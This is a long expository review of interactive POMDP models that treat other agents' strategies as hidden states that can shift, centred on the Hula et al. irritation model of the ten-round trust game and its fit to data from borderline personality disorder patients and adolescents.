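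A level-0 seller's behaviour varies from day to day because it keeps redrawing its rule, but X never changes. The transition function covers only the physical state, as in the original I-POMDP. Wunder and colleagues restate the non-manipulability assumption as an agent "does not directly control other agents".

The level-1 seller's estimate also relies on X being fixed, since it weights a stay on day 2 the same as one on day 90. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi had already included such a model, with a "fixed but unknown distribution" over actions, among their simple subintentional models.

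The non-manipulability assumption also holds at level 2. A seller who stays put can draw level-1 sellers across the island, but only by changing their estimates of how steady that seller is. The parameter w and the way they respond to their estimates stay the same. The assumption allows this kind of influence through observation. The survey by Hernandez-Leal and colleagues lists "No" for the PI-POMDP under opponent adaptation, as it does for the I-POMDP.

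Some real competitors switched between rules. Sykulski and colleagues describe a Carnegie Mellon program, ACT-R, that alternated between staying and following depending on how well it was doing. A program from Yahoo! stayed put until its payoff fell below an acceptable level. Since a seller's payoff depends on where the others are, rivals could push these programs from one rule to another. The scale used by Wunder and colleagues represents ACT-R only as 0.96, a level-0 seller that hardly ever moves.

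EA2 was better suited to such changes. It multiplied the weight of each past move by 0.75 per day, so a move lost about 94% of its weight in ten days. Playing against ACT-R and a random program, EA2 switched between staying and following to keep ACT-R as its partner, and the two earned about 8.7 each. But like other ways of forgetting old evidence, this discounting could not link a change in a rival to EA2's own moves.

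*Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity* (2026) also describes a partner's policy with a few numbers, κ, and studies how a learner can adapt when they change. Each value of κ defines a separate environment, so κ is not part of the state and the learner's actions cannot change it.

### Letting X move

Hula and colleagues write that the PI-POMDP could accommodate their irritable players with "a specially-fashioned extension of the intentional state space". They add in their preprint that the framework can handle changes of strategy but "was originally designed with stationarity in mind". They did not build the extension. One way to build it is to make X part of the hidden state and give it a shift rule, which is G with the frame reduced to a single number.

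Take a level-0 seller, C, whose X can be 0, 0.5 or 1. A random choice may land on the beach where C already is, so

- Pr(C stays | X) = X + (1 − X)/12
- Pr(C moves to a given other beach | X) = (1 − X)/12

Now add an invented shift rule, loosely based on the Yahoo! program. A payoff of 6 or less lowers X by 0.5, and a payoff of 8 or more raises it by 0.5, but X never goes below 0 or above 1. Any other payoff leaves it unchanged. Payoffs depend on the joint action a, so the shift rule has the form K(X′ | X, a), which is 1 for the value of X that results and 0 for the others. An observer who sees C's action a_C then updates its belief about X by

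b′(X′) = β · Σ_X b(X) · Pr(a_C | X) · K(X′ | X, a)

Suppose the observer considers the three values of X equally likely and then sees C stay. Its probabilities for X = 0, 0.5 and 1 become 0.05, 0.33 and 0.62. If X is fixed, C will stay again tomorrow with probability 0.80. But if C earned only 6 today, X has since fallen, so the observer now assigns probability 0.38 to X = 0 and 0.62 to X = 0.5. The probability that C stays tomorrow drops to 0.37.

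The best plan changes too. Suppose B never leaves 12 o'clock, and C is at 4 o'clock with X = 1. If X is fixed, every beach from 5 to 11 o'clock earns the third seller 8 a day, so it has no reason to prefer one over another. With a moving X, the choice matters:

- At 8 o'clock, all three sellers earn 8, and C stays where it is. The third seller earns 800 over 100 days.
- At 6 o'clock, opposite B, the third seller also earns 8 on the first day, but C earns only 6 and its X falls to 0.5. With the other two opposite each other, C earns 6 wherever it goes, so X falls to 0 and stays there. The third seller expects 8.5 on the second day and 9 on each of the remaining 98, or 898.5 in total.

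The third seller therefore gains almost a hundred points by unsettling C, and a planner who treats X as fixed would miss this.

### The cost of a moving X

The first theorem's shortcut no longer works, because a level-0 seller now responds to what others do. A level-1 seller has to plan ahead instead of comparing the 12 beaches by today's payoff. Three sellers can occupy the beaches in 1,728 ways each day, so there are about 9 trillion possible four-day sequences before symmetry or approximation reduces the number.

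Tracking a rival also takes more work when X can change, because the observer can no longer rely on just the number of stays and the number of days, as it could with a fixed X. The order of events now matters, since four stays before a bad payoff mean something different from four stays after it. The observer needs a probability for every possible value of X. If X can take 11 values, the observer needs 11 probabilities for one rival and 121 for two, because the same joint action can shift both rivals' X.

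The PI-POMDP is compact because one number describes each kind of seller. A moving X adds at least two more numbers, the size of the step and the payoff that triggers it. Wunder and colleagues tried six settings of each level's parameter. Six settings for each of three numbers would give 216 kinds of level-0 seller, and the modeller would have to include the best responses to all of them at level 1. Wunder and colleagues also note that matches often settle within a few moves, which leaves little time to learn the extra numbers during play.

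A modeller can limit the computation required by fixing the form of the shift in advance and keeping the game small. Hula and colleagues did both for the trust game, giving each player five choices and limiting plans to four steps. Their irritable player has a calm policy, an irritated policy and a weight between them that shifts with the partner's actions.

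## Irritation in the trust game: how the model works

The trust game has two players, an investor and a trustee, and lasts ten rounds. In each round the investor receives 20 units of money and sends the trustee any amount a_I of it. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee sends back any part of the result, a_T. Their payoffs for the round are

- investor: χ_I = 20 − a_I + a_T
- trustee: χ_T = 3a_I − a_T

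If the investor sends all 20 and the trustee returns half of the resulting 60, each earns 30. If the investor sends nothing, it keeps its 20 and the trustee gets nothing. Both players know the rules and see every move, but they never meet.

If both players cared only about money, and knew this about each other, the investor would never invest. The trustee would keep everything in the last round, so the investor would send nothing in that round, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round in turn. Real players usually invest and return substantial amounts.

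To keep the calculations manageable, Hula and colleagues round investments to 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20, and returns to none, a sixth, a third, a half or two thirds of the tripled amount.

### Guilt, foresight and noise

Their irritation model builds on an earlier I-POMDP of the same game. Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015), in *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange*, gave each player a level of guilt, α, which measures how much the player dislikes earning more than its partner. The trustee's utility for a round is

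r_T = χ_T − α · max { χ_T − χ_I , 0 }

and the investor's has the same form with the roles swapped. Guilt can be 0, 0.4 or 1. For a trustee who has just received 60, the possible returns have these utilities:

| Amount returned | No guilt (α = 0) | Some guilt (α = 0.4) | Full guilt (α = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 36 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 34 | 10 |
| 20 | 40 | 32 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
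| 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

While the trustee is ahead, each unit it returns lowers its payoff by 1 and narrows the gap between the players' payoffs by 2. Sharing therefore raises its utility for the round only if α is above 0.5. A trustee with α = 0.4 would slightly prefer to keep everything.

Players choose action a with a probability proportional to e^(βQ(a)), a rule known as softmax, so they do not always take the best action. Q(a) is the utility the player expects from a over the rounds it plans for, and a higher β makes choices less random. When β = 1/3, as in the 2015 model, and the trustee considers only the current round, a trustee with no guilt (α = 0) keeps all 60 about 96% of the time. With α = 0.4 it keeps everything 52% of the time and returns half 7% of the time, and with α = 1 it returns half 93% of the time.

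Each player knows its own guilt and must infer its partner's. It starts with a weight of 1 on each of the three possible levels of guilt. After each move by the partner, it adds to each weight the probability that a partner with that level of guilt would have made the move. If the trustee in the table returns half, an investor who expects trustees to think only of the current round ends up with weights of 1.00, 1.07 and 1.93. The probability it assigns to full guilt rises from 0.33 to 0.48, whereas exact Bayesian updating would raise it to 0.93. Like the remedy of Albrecht and colleagues, this rule adds probabilities instead of multiplying them, so the player learns slowly and never rules out any level of guilt.

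Players also differ in reasoning level and planning horizon. A level −1 player neither learns nor plans, and assumes its partner is equally likely to have any level of guilt. Every higher-level player learns about its partner, which it assumes is one level below itself. The horizon, P, is the number of future steps a player takes into account. It matters most to a trustee with α = 0.4, who can gain by building up trust and exploiting it later. Hula and colleagues show in the supplement to their 2017 preprint that such a trustee starts exploiting a naive investor too early if its horizon is 2, and earns much less than it would with a horizon of 4.

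In their 2015 model, Hula and colleagues assumed that neither player's guilt changes during the ten rounds. A poor return could therefore lower the investor's opinion of the trustee but could not make the investor angry. Real investors sometimes cut their investment to zero straight after a poor return, which the model seldom reproduced.

### What an irritated player does

The 2018 model adds a second way of choosing, the irritated policy. An irritated player has a horizon of 0, no guilt and a β of 1/2, and it ignores all the beliefs it has formed about its partner. *Multi-Round Trust Game quantifies inter-individual differences in Social Exchange* (Hula, Moutoussis and colleagues, 2020) describes this last change as a drop to reasoning level −1.

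An irritated trustee tends to keep the money. An irritated investor needs another rule, because the 2018 model also gives investors a degree of risk aversion, ω, between 0.4 and 1.8. An investor values the money it keeps at ω(20 − a_I) instead of 20 − a_I, so one with a low ω is willing to risk its money. When an investor is irritated, the model raises any ω below 1 to 1. Hula and colleagues explain that irritated investors might otherwise fail to punish anyone.

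A calculation shows why. Take an irritated investor who considers the three levels of guilt equally likely and expects trustees to think only of the current round, also with β = 1/2. Its choices would be as follows:

| Investment | Expected return | Value if ω = 1 | Probability if ω = 1 | Value if ω = 0.4 | Probability if ω = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 20.0 | 79% | 8.0 | 8% |
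| 5 | 1.0 | 16.0 | 11% | 7.0 | 5% |
| 10 | 4.7 | 14.7 | 6% | 8.7 | 11% |
| 15 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 3% | 10.5 | 27% |
| 20 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 1% | 11.7 | 50% |

Without the extra rule, the investor with ω = 0.4 would respond to an insult by handing over everything half the time.

The investor with ω = 1 withholds its money because, with no plans and no memory of its partner, investing seems unlikely to pay off, not because it wants to change the trustee's behavior. *Self-reported childhood family adversity is linked to an attenuated gain of trust*, a later study that uses the model, also distinguishes irritation from strategic retaliation and calls the irritated state a "mentalization breakdown". A calm investor who plans ahead may also cut its investment, but because of what it has learned about the trustee.

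### How irritation rises and falls

A player is rarely just calm or irritated. Its actual policy π mixes the two:

π(a, h) = (1 − v) · π_calm(a, h) + v · π_irritated(a, h)

Here h is the history of the game and v is the irritation weight, which starts at 0 and never exceeds 1. If a calm investor would send nothing 5% of the time and an irritated one 79% of the time, an investor with v = 0.5 sends nothing 42% of the time. At v = 0.5 the player has an even chance of acting fully irritated, rather than always acting with half its usual guilt and foresight. The player also keeps its beliefs about the partner, because the calm part of the mixture still uses them.

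After each of the partner's moves, the player compares the investment or return with what it expected from its current model of the partner, then updates v:

- if the move was worse than expected, new v = min { v + ζ , 1 }
- if the move was better than expected, new v = max { v − ζ , 0 }

The step size ζ is the player's irritability, a fixed trait that can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A player with ζ = 0 never becomes irritated, while one with ζ = 1 becomes fully irritated after one disappointment and calms down completely after one pleasant surprise.

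This is a shift rule in the sense of G, extended to depend on what the player expected. In Battigalli and colleagues' model, anger also starts from a disappointed expectation, but frustration grows with the size of the disappointment. In the trust game, a return slightly below expectations irritates the investor exactly as much as no return at all. The rule also doesn't depend on intentions, so a well-meaning partner who makes a low return by chance under the softmax causes as much irritation as a greedy one.

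Since ζ governs both increases and decreases in irritation, the model can't represent someone who is quick to anger but slow to calm down. Hula and colleagues call their account of irritation highly simplified and argue that ten rounds provide too little data for a more complex one.

### Inferring the trait and computing the mood

To predict how the investor will react, the trustee needs to know v, which it cannot see and which changes from round to round. This would normally require a belief over every combination of ζ and v. In this model, the trustee needs a belief only over ζ, because for any assumed value of ζ it can calculate v exactly by replaying the game so far.

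Suppose the trustee has made two returns that were worse than the investor expected, followed by one that was better. The five possible values of ζ then imply these irritation weights:

| Irritability ζ | After the first poor return | After the second poor return | After the good return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
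| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The trustee has to consider only five values of v, one for each ζ, although 15 combinations of ζ and v can occur during a game. To predict the investor's next move, it works out the mixed policy for each ζ and averages these policies, weighting each by how likely it thinks that ζ is. After seeing the move, it updates its beliefs about ζ. In this example, an investor with ζ = 0.5 is the most likely to retaliate next, because the more irritable ones have already calmed down further.

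The device requires the trustee to know both what the investor has seen and what the investor expected. Every move is public, so the trustee knows the first. If the investor also made private observations, as j does in the tiger game, each ζ would be compatible with several values of v, and the trustee would need a belief over those values. The investor's expectations matter because they determine which returns count as poor. The trustee derives them from its model of the investor, which assumes that the investor reasons one level below the trustee. If that assumption is wrong, the trustee may misjudge which of its returns irritated the investor.

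### Expecting a partner to be irritable

Players begin the game with different opinions about how irritable their partner is likely to be. Hula and colleagues define five awareness settings, each of which puts starting weights on the five values of ζ. Dividing each weight by the total gives the starting probabilities:

| Setting | Weights on ζ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | Partner never irritable (ζ = 0) | Partner irritable to some degree |
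| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorant | 400, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Optimistic | 4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Realistic | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pessimistic | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Fatalistic | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 400 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

The fatalistic player is also almost certain that its partner has the highest irritability, ζ = 1. In the other four settings, the player considers all the irritable values equally likely.

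The larger a player's initial weights, the more slowly it changes its mind. Players update these weights as they do the weights for guilt, so each move adds at most 1 to any of them. Even after ten moves in a row that every irritable partner would certainly make and a calm partner never would, an ignorant player would end the game with a probability of only 0.09 that its partner is irritable. The ignorant and fatalistic settings effectively fix a player's beliefs about its partner's irritability. The realistic player's initial weights add up to only 0.8, so it responds most to evidence.

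Taken literally, the update changes the player's beliefs even when a move gives no information about ζ. A move that is equally likely under all five values adds the same amount to every weight, which makes the weights more equal. A realistic player's total weight on the four irritable values would therefore drift from 0.5 towards 0.8. The published simulation shows no such drift in the opening rounds, so the program presumably handles uninformative moves differently.

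Players never consider their own future irritation, whatever their awareness setting. An irritable investor planning its next four steps assumes it will stay calm, even if it expects the trustee to become irritated. Hula and colleagues base this assumption on the cold-to-hot empathy gap, the finding that people in a calm ("cold") state fail to appreciate how they will behave in an emotional ("hot") one.

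The model applies the gap only to a player's view of itself. Psychologists have found that calm people also underestimate the effect of hot states on others. The ignorant setting can represent this, but it is a separate parameter, so a player can be realistic about its partner's temper without recognizing its own.

### Two simulated games

Hula and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with two simulated games. In both, the investor has ζ = 0.5 and reasons at level 2, while the trustee has ζ = 0 and reasons at level 1. Both players have α = 0.4 and a horizon of 4. The researchers fixed the opening moves, including a poor return by the trustee in round 2, when the investor expected half.

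In the first game, both players are realistic about irritability:

1. The poor return in round 2 raises the investor's v from 0 to 0.5. The trustee's probability that the investor is irritable stays at 0.5, because it has not yet seen a reaction.
2. In round 3, the investor retaliates. The trustee now assigns a probability of 0.58 to the investor being irritable.
3. In round 4, the trustee returns more than the investor expected. Under the update rule, this brings v back to 0.

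Cooperation then resumes, and the trustee avoids irritating the investor again until the end of the game. The trustee's belief that the investor is irritable has risen only from 0.5 to 0.58, but the trustee is willing to pay for the repair because another rupture would be expensive.

The second game is identical except that both players are ignorant. The trustee sees the same retaliation but does not realize that its own return provoked it, so it misses the chance to repair the damage in round 3. The investor's v rises to 1, investments stay low for the rest of the game, and the trustee earns very little.

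Repair is harder at this point partly because the rules let the trustee make a generous return only when the investor has sent something. By the calculation above, a fully irritated investor with ω = 1 sends something in only about one round in five. With seven rounds left, the trustee could expect one or two opportunities, and it would need two good returns to bring v down from 1 to 0.

Each of these games is a single run with a deliberately inserted insult, so they show how the mechanism works but not how often it matters. The supplement to the preprint gives averages over 200 simulated games between a level-0 investor and a level-1 trustee. An aware trustee kept an irritable investor's contributions almost as high as a non-irritable investor's by returning more, and it delayed exploitation until the last rounds. When the trustee was unaware, the irritable investor's v rose quickly and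 fell only when the trustee happened to make a good return.

Awareness also had a disadvantage for the trustee. When the investor could not be irritated, an unaware trustee attracted nearly as much money as an aware one and returned less. Hula and colleagues explain that the unaware trustee knows exactly which returns will confuse a level-0 investor's inferences about the trustee's guilt. An aware trustee has to allow for irritability from the start, so it must "play along" with the investor's expectations and is less effective at misleading the investor.

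The mere possibility of irritation therefore protects naive investors, including those who never get irritated, as long as trustees believe in it.

### The cost of the calculation

A player has to predict its partner's reply in each possible future. For each combination of guilt and irritability the partner might have, the algorithm calculates v from the history, works out the partner's calm policy at one reasoning level below the player's, and mixes in the irritated policy. It then averages the results, weighting each combination by how likely the player believes it is.

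The 2015 version explored possible futures by random sampling. The 2018 version calculates them exactly and keeps the results for lower reasoning levels in memory so that higher levels can reuse them. As a result, computing time grows in proportion to the reasoning level, whereas it grows exponentially in other methods for I-POMDPs. A ten-round game between a level-4 investor and a level-3 trustee, both with a horizon of 4, takes less than two minutes and 0.8 gigabytes of memory.

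The time still grows exponentially with the horizon. A round has 21 possible outcomes, because the trustee has five options after any investment above zero and one after zero. Four rounds can unfold in 194,481 ways and seven rounds in about 1.8 billion. Hula and colleagues therefore cut the longest horizon from 7 to 4. They report that the shorter horizon reproduced all the behaviour they had seen with a horizon of 7, but accept that it may have eliminated more complex behaviour.

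Irritation also undermines two simplifications that Hula and colleagues proved in 2015. One was that a level-0 player's calculations depend only on which moves have occurred, not their order, which reduces the 194,481 sequences to 10,626 combinations. With irritation, the order matters. If ζ is 0.5, a poor return followed by a good one leaves v at 0, but a good return followed by a poor one leaves v at 0.5.

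The other was that a level-0 trustee gains nothing from planning ahead. The proof explicitly requires that the trustee's actions cannot change how the investor chooses. It led to the conclusion that only even reasoning levels matter for investors and only odd ones for trustees above level 0. The 2018 model keeps that restriction on levels. But a level-0 trustee who believes the investor may be irritable has a reason to plan, because it may lose the next investment if it returns too little now.

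### How far this breaks the assumption

Hula and colleagues say their model goes beyond the non-manipulability assumption, but their preprint and published paper describe that assumption differently. It excludes actions that change "the decision making preferences of the other agents" in the preprint, and actions that change "the reward evaluation function of the other agents directly" in the published paper. Both descriptions are narrower than Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's original assumption, which ruled out any direct change to other agents' models.

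The trustee affects v only through its returns, which the investor sees and finds irritating or not depending on its own expectations. The word "directly" in the published version therefore overstates the break with non-manipulability. The model does give up the constant frame, because the investor's guilt is part of its reward function and its horizon is part of its optimality criterion, and both change during play. Even this break depends on describing the players as intentional, because once ζ is given, a fixed function from histories to choices would produce the same behaviour.

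The difference between the two wordings matters for players who already have no guilt. If an investor has α = 0 and ω = 1, irritation doesn't change its reward function, because an irritated investor has the same values. But the investor does stop planning and ignore what it has learned about the trustee, and its choices may become more or less random. Irritating this investor would violate the assumption under the 2005 definition, where the planning horizon is part of the frame, but not under the published wording.

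## Irritation in the trust game: how well it fits human play

Hula and colleagues tested their model on games that King-Casas and colleagues had recorded for a 2008 study of borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by unstable relationships and impulsivity. Each of 93 healthy investors played ten rounds with a different trustee. Fifty-five trustees had the disorder, and the other 38 were healthy controls matched to them in age, gender, IQ and socio-economic status.

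Investors sent about half their money on average. In the second half of the game, those paired with patients sent considerably less than those paired with controls. King-Casas and colleagues attributed this to patients' failure to repair cooperation. When investments fell, healthy trustees tended to return more, which coaxed the investor into sending more again. Patients were more likely to return even less or to keep everything.

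### What the 2015 model missed

Hula and colleagues first simulated each pair with their earlier model, which had neither irritation nor risk aversion, using the parameters that best fitted that pair. The model overestimated by about 30% how much investors paired with patients would invest. It also underestimated how generous the control trustees were.

The model did worse on timing. In one example game from Hula and colleagues, a patient made a poor return in round 3 and the investor sent nothing in round 4, as happened again in rounds 6 and 7. A generous return in round 8 kept the investor sending money, though not much. In round 10 the patient returned nothing. Hula and colleagues simulated this game 200 times, giving the model the real history before each round. The simulated investor sent nothing in only 11% of runs in round 4 and 13.5% in round 7.

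### What each addition explains

Their measure of misfit is the negative log-likelihood, which sums the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to a player's ten choices. Lower is better, and a model that gives all five options equal probability scores 10 × ln 5 = 16.1. Converting a score back with exp(−score/10) gives the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigned to the player's choices.

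| Model | Investor misfit | Typical probability | Trustee misfit | Typical probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without either addition | 12.96 | 27% | 11.37 | 32% |
| With risk aversion | 9.68 | 38% | 9.5 | 39% |
| With risk aversion and irritation | 8.4 | 43% | 7.6 | 47% |

For investors, the risk-aversion step accounts for 3.28 of the 4.56 total improvement, or 72%. Risk aversion is a fixed trait that the trustee cannot change, so most of the gain in predicting investors does not come from changes in internal state. Trustees instead have a fixed belief about the investor's risk aversion, and for them the two steps contribute almost equally (1.87 and 1.9).

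These shares depend partly on the order of the steps. Risk aversion was added first, so its share includes anything that either addition could have explained, such as an investor sending little for most of the game. The first step also seems to have added a second parameter, since the published scores imply that the model went from three parameters per player to five, and then to seven at the end. The second parameter was β, the noise in people's choices, because Hula and colleagues elsewhere call this the model with "variable temperature and risk aversion". Some of the 72% may therefore reflect only that some people choose more erratically than others.

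The irritation step adds two parameters, irritability and awareness of the partner's irritability. Extra parameters improve the fit even when they describe nothing real. Under the approximation behind Hula and colleagues' significance test, two useless parameters would lower a player's misfit by about 1 on average. The investors' improvement of 1.28 is only slightly more than that, but across 93 investors the excess is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006). The trustees' improvement is much clearer (p below 10⁻¹²). The approximation is rough when each player makes ten choices and each parameter can take only a few values.

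Hula and colleagues also compared the models with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which doubles the misfit and adds a penalty for each parameter. For ten choices, the usual penalty is ln 10, or 2.30, but they used a small-sample correction that reduces it to ln 10 − ln 2π, or 0.46. With the smaller penalty, irritation improves the score from 21.68 to 20.05 for investors and from 21.4 to 18.5 for trustees. With the usual penalty, the same misfits would make the score worse, rising from 30.9 to 32.9 for investors and from 30.5 to 31.3 for trustees, so irritation would not justify its two parameters.

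The sudden drops are better evidence for irritation than the average misfit. With both risk aversion and irritation in the model, the simulated investor in the example game sent nothing in 43% of runs in round 4 and 53% in round 7. In the supplement to their preprint, Hula and colleagues report that risk aversion alone produced these drops in only 23% of runs. Risk aversion makes zeros more common in general, whereas irritation makes them more likely straight after a poor return. But they chose this one game to illustrate the old model's failure, and they fitted the parameters to the same ten rounds they then simulated.

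The full model also matched the group averages better, and its investments and returns no longer differed significantly from the real ones. With risk aversion alone, the simulated control trustees still returned too little.

### Patients and controls

Before fitting the model, Hula and colleagues expected patients to differ from controls either in their own irritability or in their awareness that the investor might be irritable. They found the difference in awareness, with more patients than controls having the "ignorant" setting (p = 0.03), under which a trustee practically rules out an irritable investor. Patients also had less guilt on average (0.32 versus 0.49, p = 0.04), and more of them had none (p = 0.02). None of these results would remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

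Hula and colleagues then combined the two differences by calling a trustee "perilous" if it had no guilt, was ignorant of irritability, or both. A trustee without guilt may exploit the investor deliberately, and an ignorant one may do so by accident. By this definition, 33 of 55 patients (60%) were perilous, compared with 11 of 38 controls (29%). This difference (p = 0.003) does remain significant after correction for the seven comparisons they counted.

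When Hula and colleagues sorted the games by whether the trustee was perilous, the remaining differences between patients and controls were no longer significant. They suggest that perilousness might identify a clinically distinct subgroup of patients. However, only 11 controls were perilous and only 22 patients were not, so these comparisons could easily have missed a real difference.

The category is also post hoc, which the correction doesn't fix. Hula and colleagues built it from the two traits on which the groups had already differed, and tested it on the same people. They acknowledge this, and wrote that they were collecting new data to test the category.

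It is also unclear which trustees the comparison covers. The text defines perilous trustees as guiltless or ignorant, but the caption to the figure showing their games defines them as irritable or ignorant. An irritable trustee with full guilt who knows that investors can be irritable would be perilous under the caption's definition but not the text's. The 60% and 29% follow the text's definition, but the investment and return profiles in the figure may use either.

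At least one later summary gets the main result wrong. *A Model of Trust Processes in Borderline Personality Disorder* (Preti, Richetin and colleagues, 2023), a systematic review of 29 studies, states that patients acted as trustors and experienced more irritation than controls. The patients were trustees, and they differed from controls in being less aware of irritability in others. The review's own table of studies describes them as "less aware".

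According to the model, the internal state that shifts is the investor's, and all the investors were healthy. The patient contributes to the breakdown by failing to foresee the shift or, if the patient is a trustee without guilt, by having less reason to share. A quick temper in the patient would be a different problem and would presumably call for different treatment.

### What ten choices can reveal

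Hula and colleagues' model uses seven parameters to account for ten choices, which they call an "uncomfortable characteristic." The parameters can take 28,800 combinations of values, and the researchers select the one that best fits each player's choices. Very different combinations might explain the same ten choices about equally well.

To check this, they simulated new games using the parameters fitted to real participants, then fitted the model to those games. They concluded that the fits broadly recover the true parameters. But their test was lenient because it counted a neighbouring value as a success. Guilt has only three possible values, so when a simulated player's true guilt was the middle value, 0.4, any estimate counted as a success.

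Even so, the fits often misclassified irritable players as calm because nothing in the ten rounds had provoked them. An estimate of ζ = 0 therefore means only that a player showed no irritation, and the player may still be irritable. The experiment wasn't designed to provoke anyone, and the fits underestimate irritability overall. This weakens the finding that patients were no more irritable than controls, because some irritable patients may never have been provoked.

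The awareness parameter was unreliable for investors and slightly more reliable for trustees, who have more need to keep their partner's trust. This is somewhat reassuring for the patient result, which depends on the trustees' awareness. Other parameters can obscure one another. A very risk-averse investor sends so little throughout the game that almost nothing else can be learned about either player. Trustees who seemed to believe that their investor was very risk-averse also tended to seem irritable, and Hula and colleagues could not rule out that the fitting had failed to separate this belief from irritability.

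They also tested their method on simulated data, and it nearly always identified the model that had generated the data. The exception was trustee data from the original model, which the method attributed to the version with risk aversion and variable noise. So for trustees, at least, the method can select a model with parameters that played no part in generating the data.

Hula and colleagues had no additional clinical scales or personality measures for these participants, which would help to settle what the parameters measure. In a different group, they compared the parameters with behaviour in another game about dividing money, and took the relationship as a reason to expect that the parameters capture something general. They still regarded the model's psychiatric validity as unproven.

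### Adolescents and family adversity

Hula and colleagues later fitted the same seven parameters to 784 people aged 14 to 25, who all played as investors. The participants believed they were playing with another young person, but the trustee was a program that drew on recorded games of healthy adults. Participants differed mainly in their fixed preferences. Older participants, males and those with higher IQs were less risk-averse, those from poorer neighbourhoods were more risk-averse, and females were more averse to unequal outcomes.

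*Self-reported childhood family adversity is linked to an attenuated gain of trust* followed 570 young people from the same project, who played again about 18 months after their first game. Investments rose with age, and risk aversion was the only parameter that changed significantly as participants grew older.

The researchers also compared versions of the model on the larger set of first games, using the BIC with the small penalty:

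| Model | Average score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- |
| All seven parameters | 26.56 |
| Without irritability and awareness | 28.33 |
| Also without risk aversion and variable noise | 29.74 |
| Random choice | 32.19 |

Irritability and awareness improve the score by 1.77 here, compared with 1.41 for risk aversion and variable noise. This reverses the 2018 order for investors in a much larger sample, which strengthens the case for irritation. The overall fit is looser, however. The scores imply that the full model gives a typical choice a probability of about 31%, compared with 43% in 2018. With the usual penalty, random choice would score better than every version of the model. That ranking is hard to believe because investments varied systematically with age, so the usual penalty is probably too severe when each person makes only ten choices.

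For 511 of the participants, the researchers combined questionnaire answers about how their parents had treated them into a score for family adversity. Participants with higher scores had higher irritability in both games (p = 0.005, against a corrected threshold of 0.007). The effect was small. Each extra point of adversity was associated with an increase of 0.006 in estimated irritability, on a scale from 0 to 1, and many participants had an estimate of zero. In a check that used only the investments, participants with more adversity also cut their investments more after an unfair return (p = 0.047).

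Trust also grew more slowly in participants who reported more adversity (p = 0.009), but irritability doesn't readily explain this. These participants were more irritable in both games, whereas slower growth would have to come from something that changed between games. The change in risk aversion varied with adversity in a way that would fit (p = 0.036), but this result was not significant after correction. The study also relied on participants' memories of their upbringing, and most reported little adversity. A program modelled on healthy adults may have provoked few of them, so some of the irritability scores of zero could belong to irritable people who were never provoked.

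### Provoking everyone

An experimenter can avoid that problem by giving every investor the same provocation. Abramov, Miellet and colleagues (2020) did this in *The paradoxical decline and growth of trust*, where 234 students played 15 rounds as investors and had 100 units to invest in each round. The students thought their trustee was another participant, but it was a program with a fixed schedule. It returned 34–44% of the tripled investment in most rounds, enough to give the investor a profit, but only 0–10% in rounds 5 to 7.

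The estimates for the average student describe a sharp fall and a slow recovery:

- round 5, before any betrayal: 46 units
- round 6, after the first poor return: 25
- round 8, after the third: 24
- round 9, after the first good return: 35
- round 15, after seven good returns: 42

Abramov and colleagues did not fit the irritation model to the students' play, but its rules allow a rough comparison. Three poor returns followed by three better-than-expected ones would bring the irritation weight v back to zero for any value of ζ. By then, in round 11, the average student was sending only about 37 units. The remaining caution could be ordinary learning, since even a calm investor has reason to doubt a trustee who has cheated three times. It could equally come from people who anger quickly and calm down slowly, whom a single ζ cannot represent. Fitting both versions of the model to the individual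 games might separate these explanations, which the averages can't do.

The students also completed a ten-item screening questionnaire for borderline traits. Abramov and colleagues expected those with more traits to react more strongly to the first betrayal, but the drop was about the same size regardless of traits. Students with more traits became less trusting while the trustee was still cooperating. They then sent more and more during the betrayals, and raised their transfers less when the good returns resumed. One explanation Abramov and colleagues offer is that these students were trying to coax the trustee back into cooperating, and stopped once it had worked.

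The similar reactions to betrayal are only loosely consistent with the 2018 finding that patients were not unusually irritable. Abramov and colleagues studied students playing as investors for no money, and only 16 of the students scored high enough to suggest the disorder. The researchers also accepted p values up to 0.10 for the effects of traits on the pattern of trust, and the decline during the cooperative rounds was significant only by that standard.

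*(Re)building Cooperation* (2026) reverses the roles. Participants played two 15-round games as the trustee, the patients' role in the 2008 data. The investor was a program with three hidden states, which the researchers had estimated from the play of human investors. Hula and colleagues had specified in advance how an irritated player behaves. With states estimated from data, researchers can check whether real investors have a state that matches that description.

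## Human trust and strategy as hidden states that a robot can change

Hula and colleagues wrote their irritation rule by hand and fitted only its strength in each person. Robotics researchers often estimate more of the rule from data. They record how people react to a robot, fit a model of how those reactions change, and have the robot use the model to plan. One early design represented the hidden state as a single number for trust, while another used a list of unnamed numbers that a neural network learned.

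### A robot that tracks trust

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Planning with trust for human-robot collaboration*, introduced the trust-POMDP, in which a person's trust in a robot is part of the hidden state. They extended it to robots that fail in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018). In their task, a person and a robot arm clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or steps in and moves the object. If the person steps in, the team earns nothing for that object. Otherwise the reward depends on the robot:

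| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Break-even chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 67% |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 75% |

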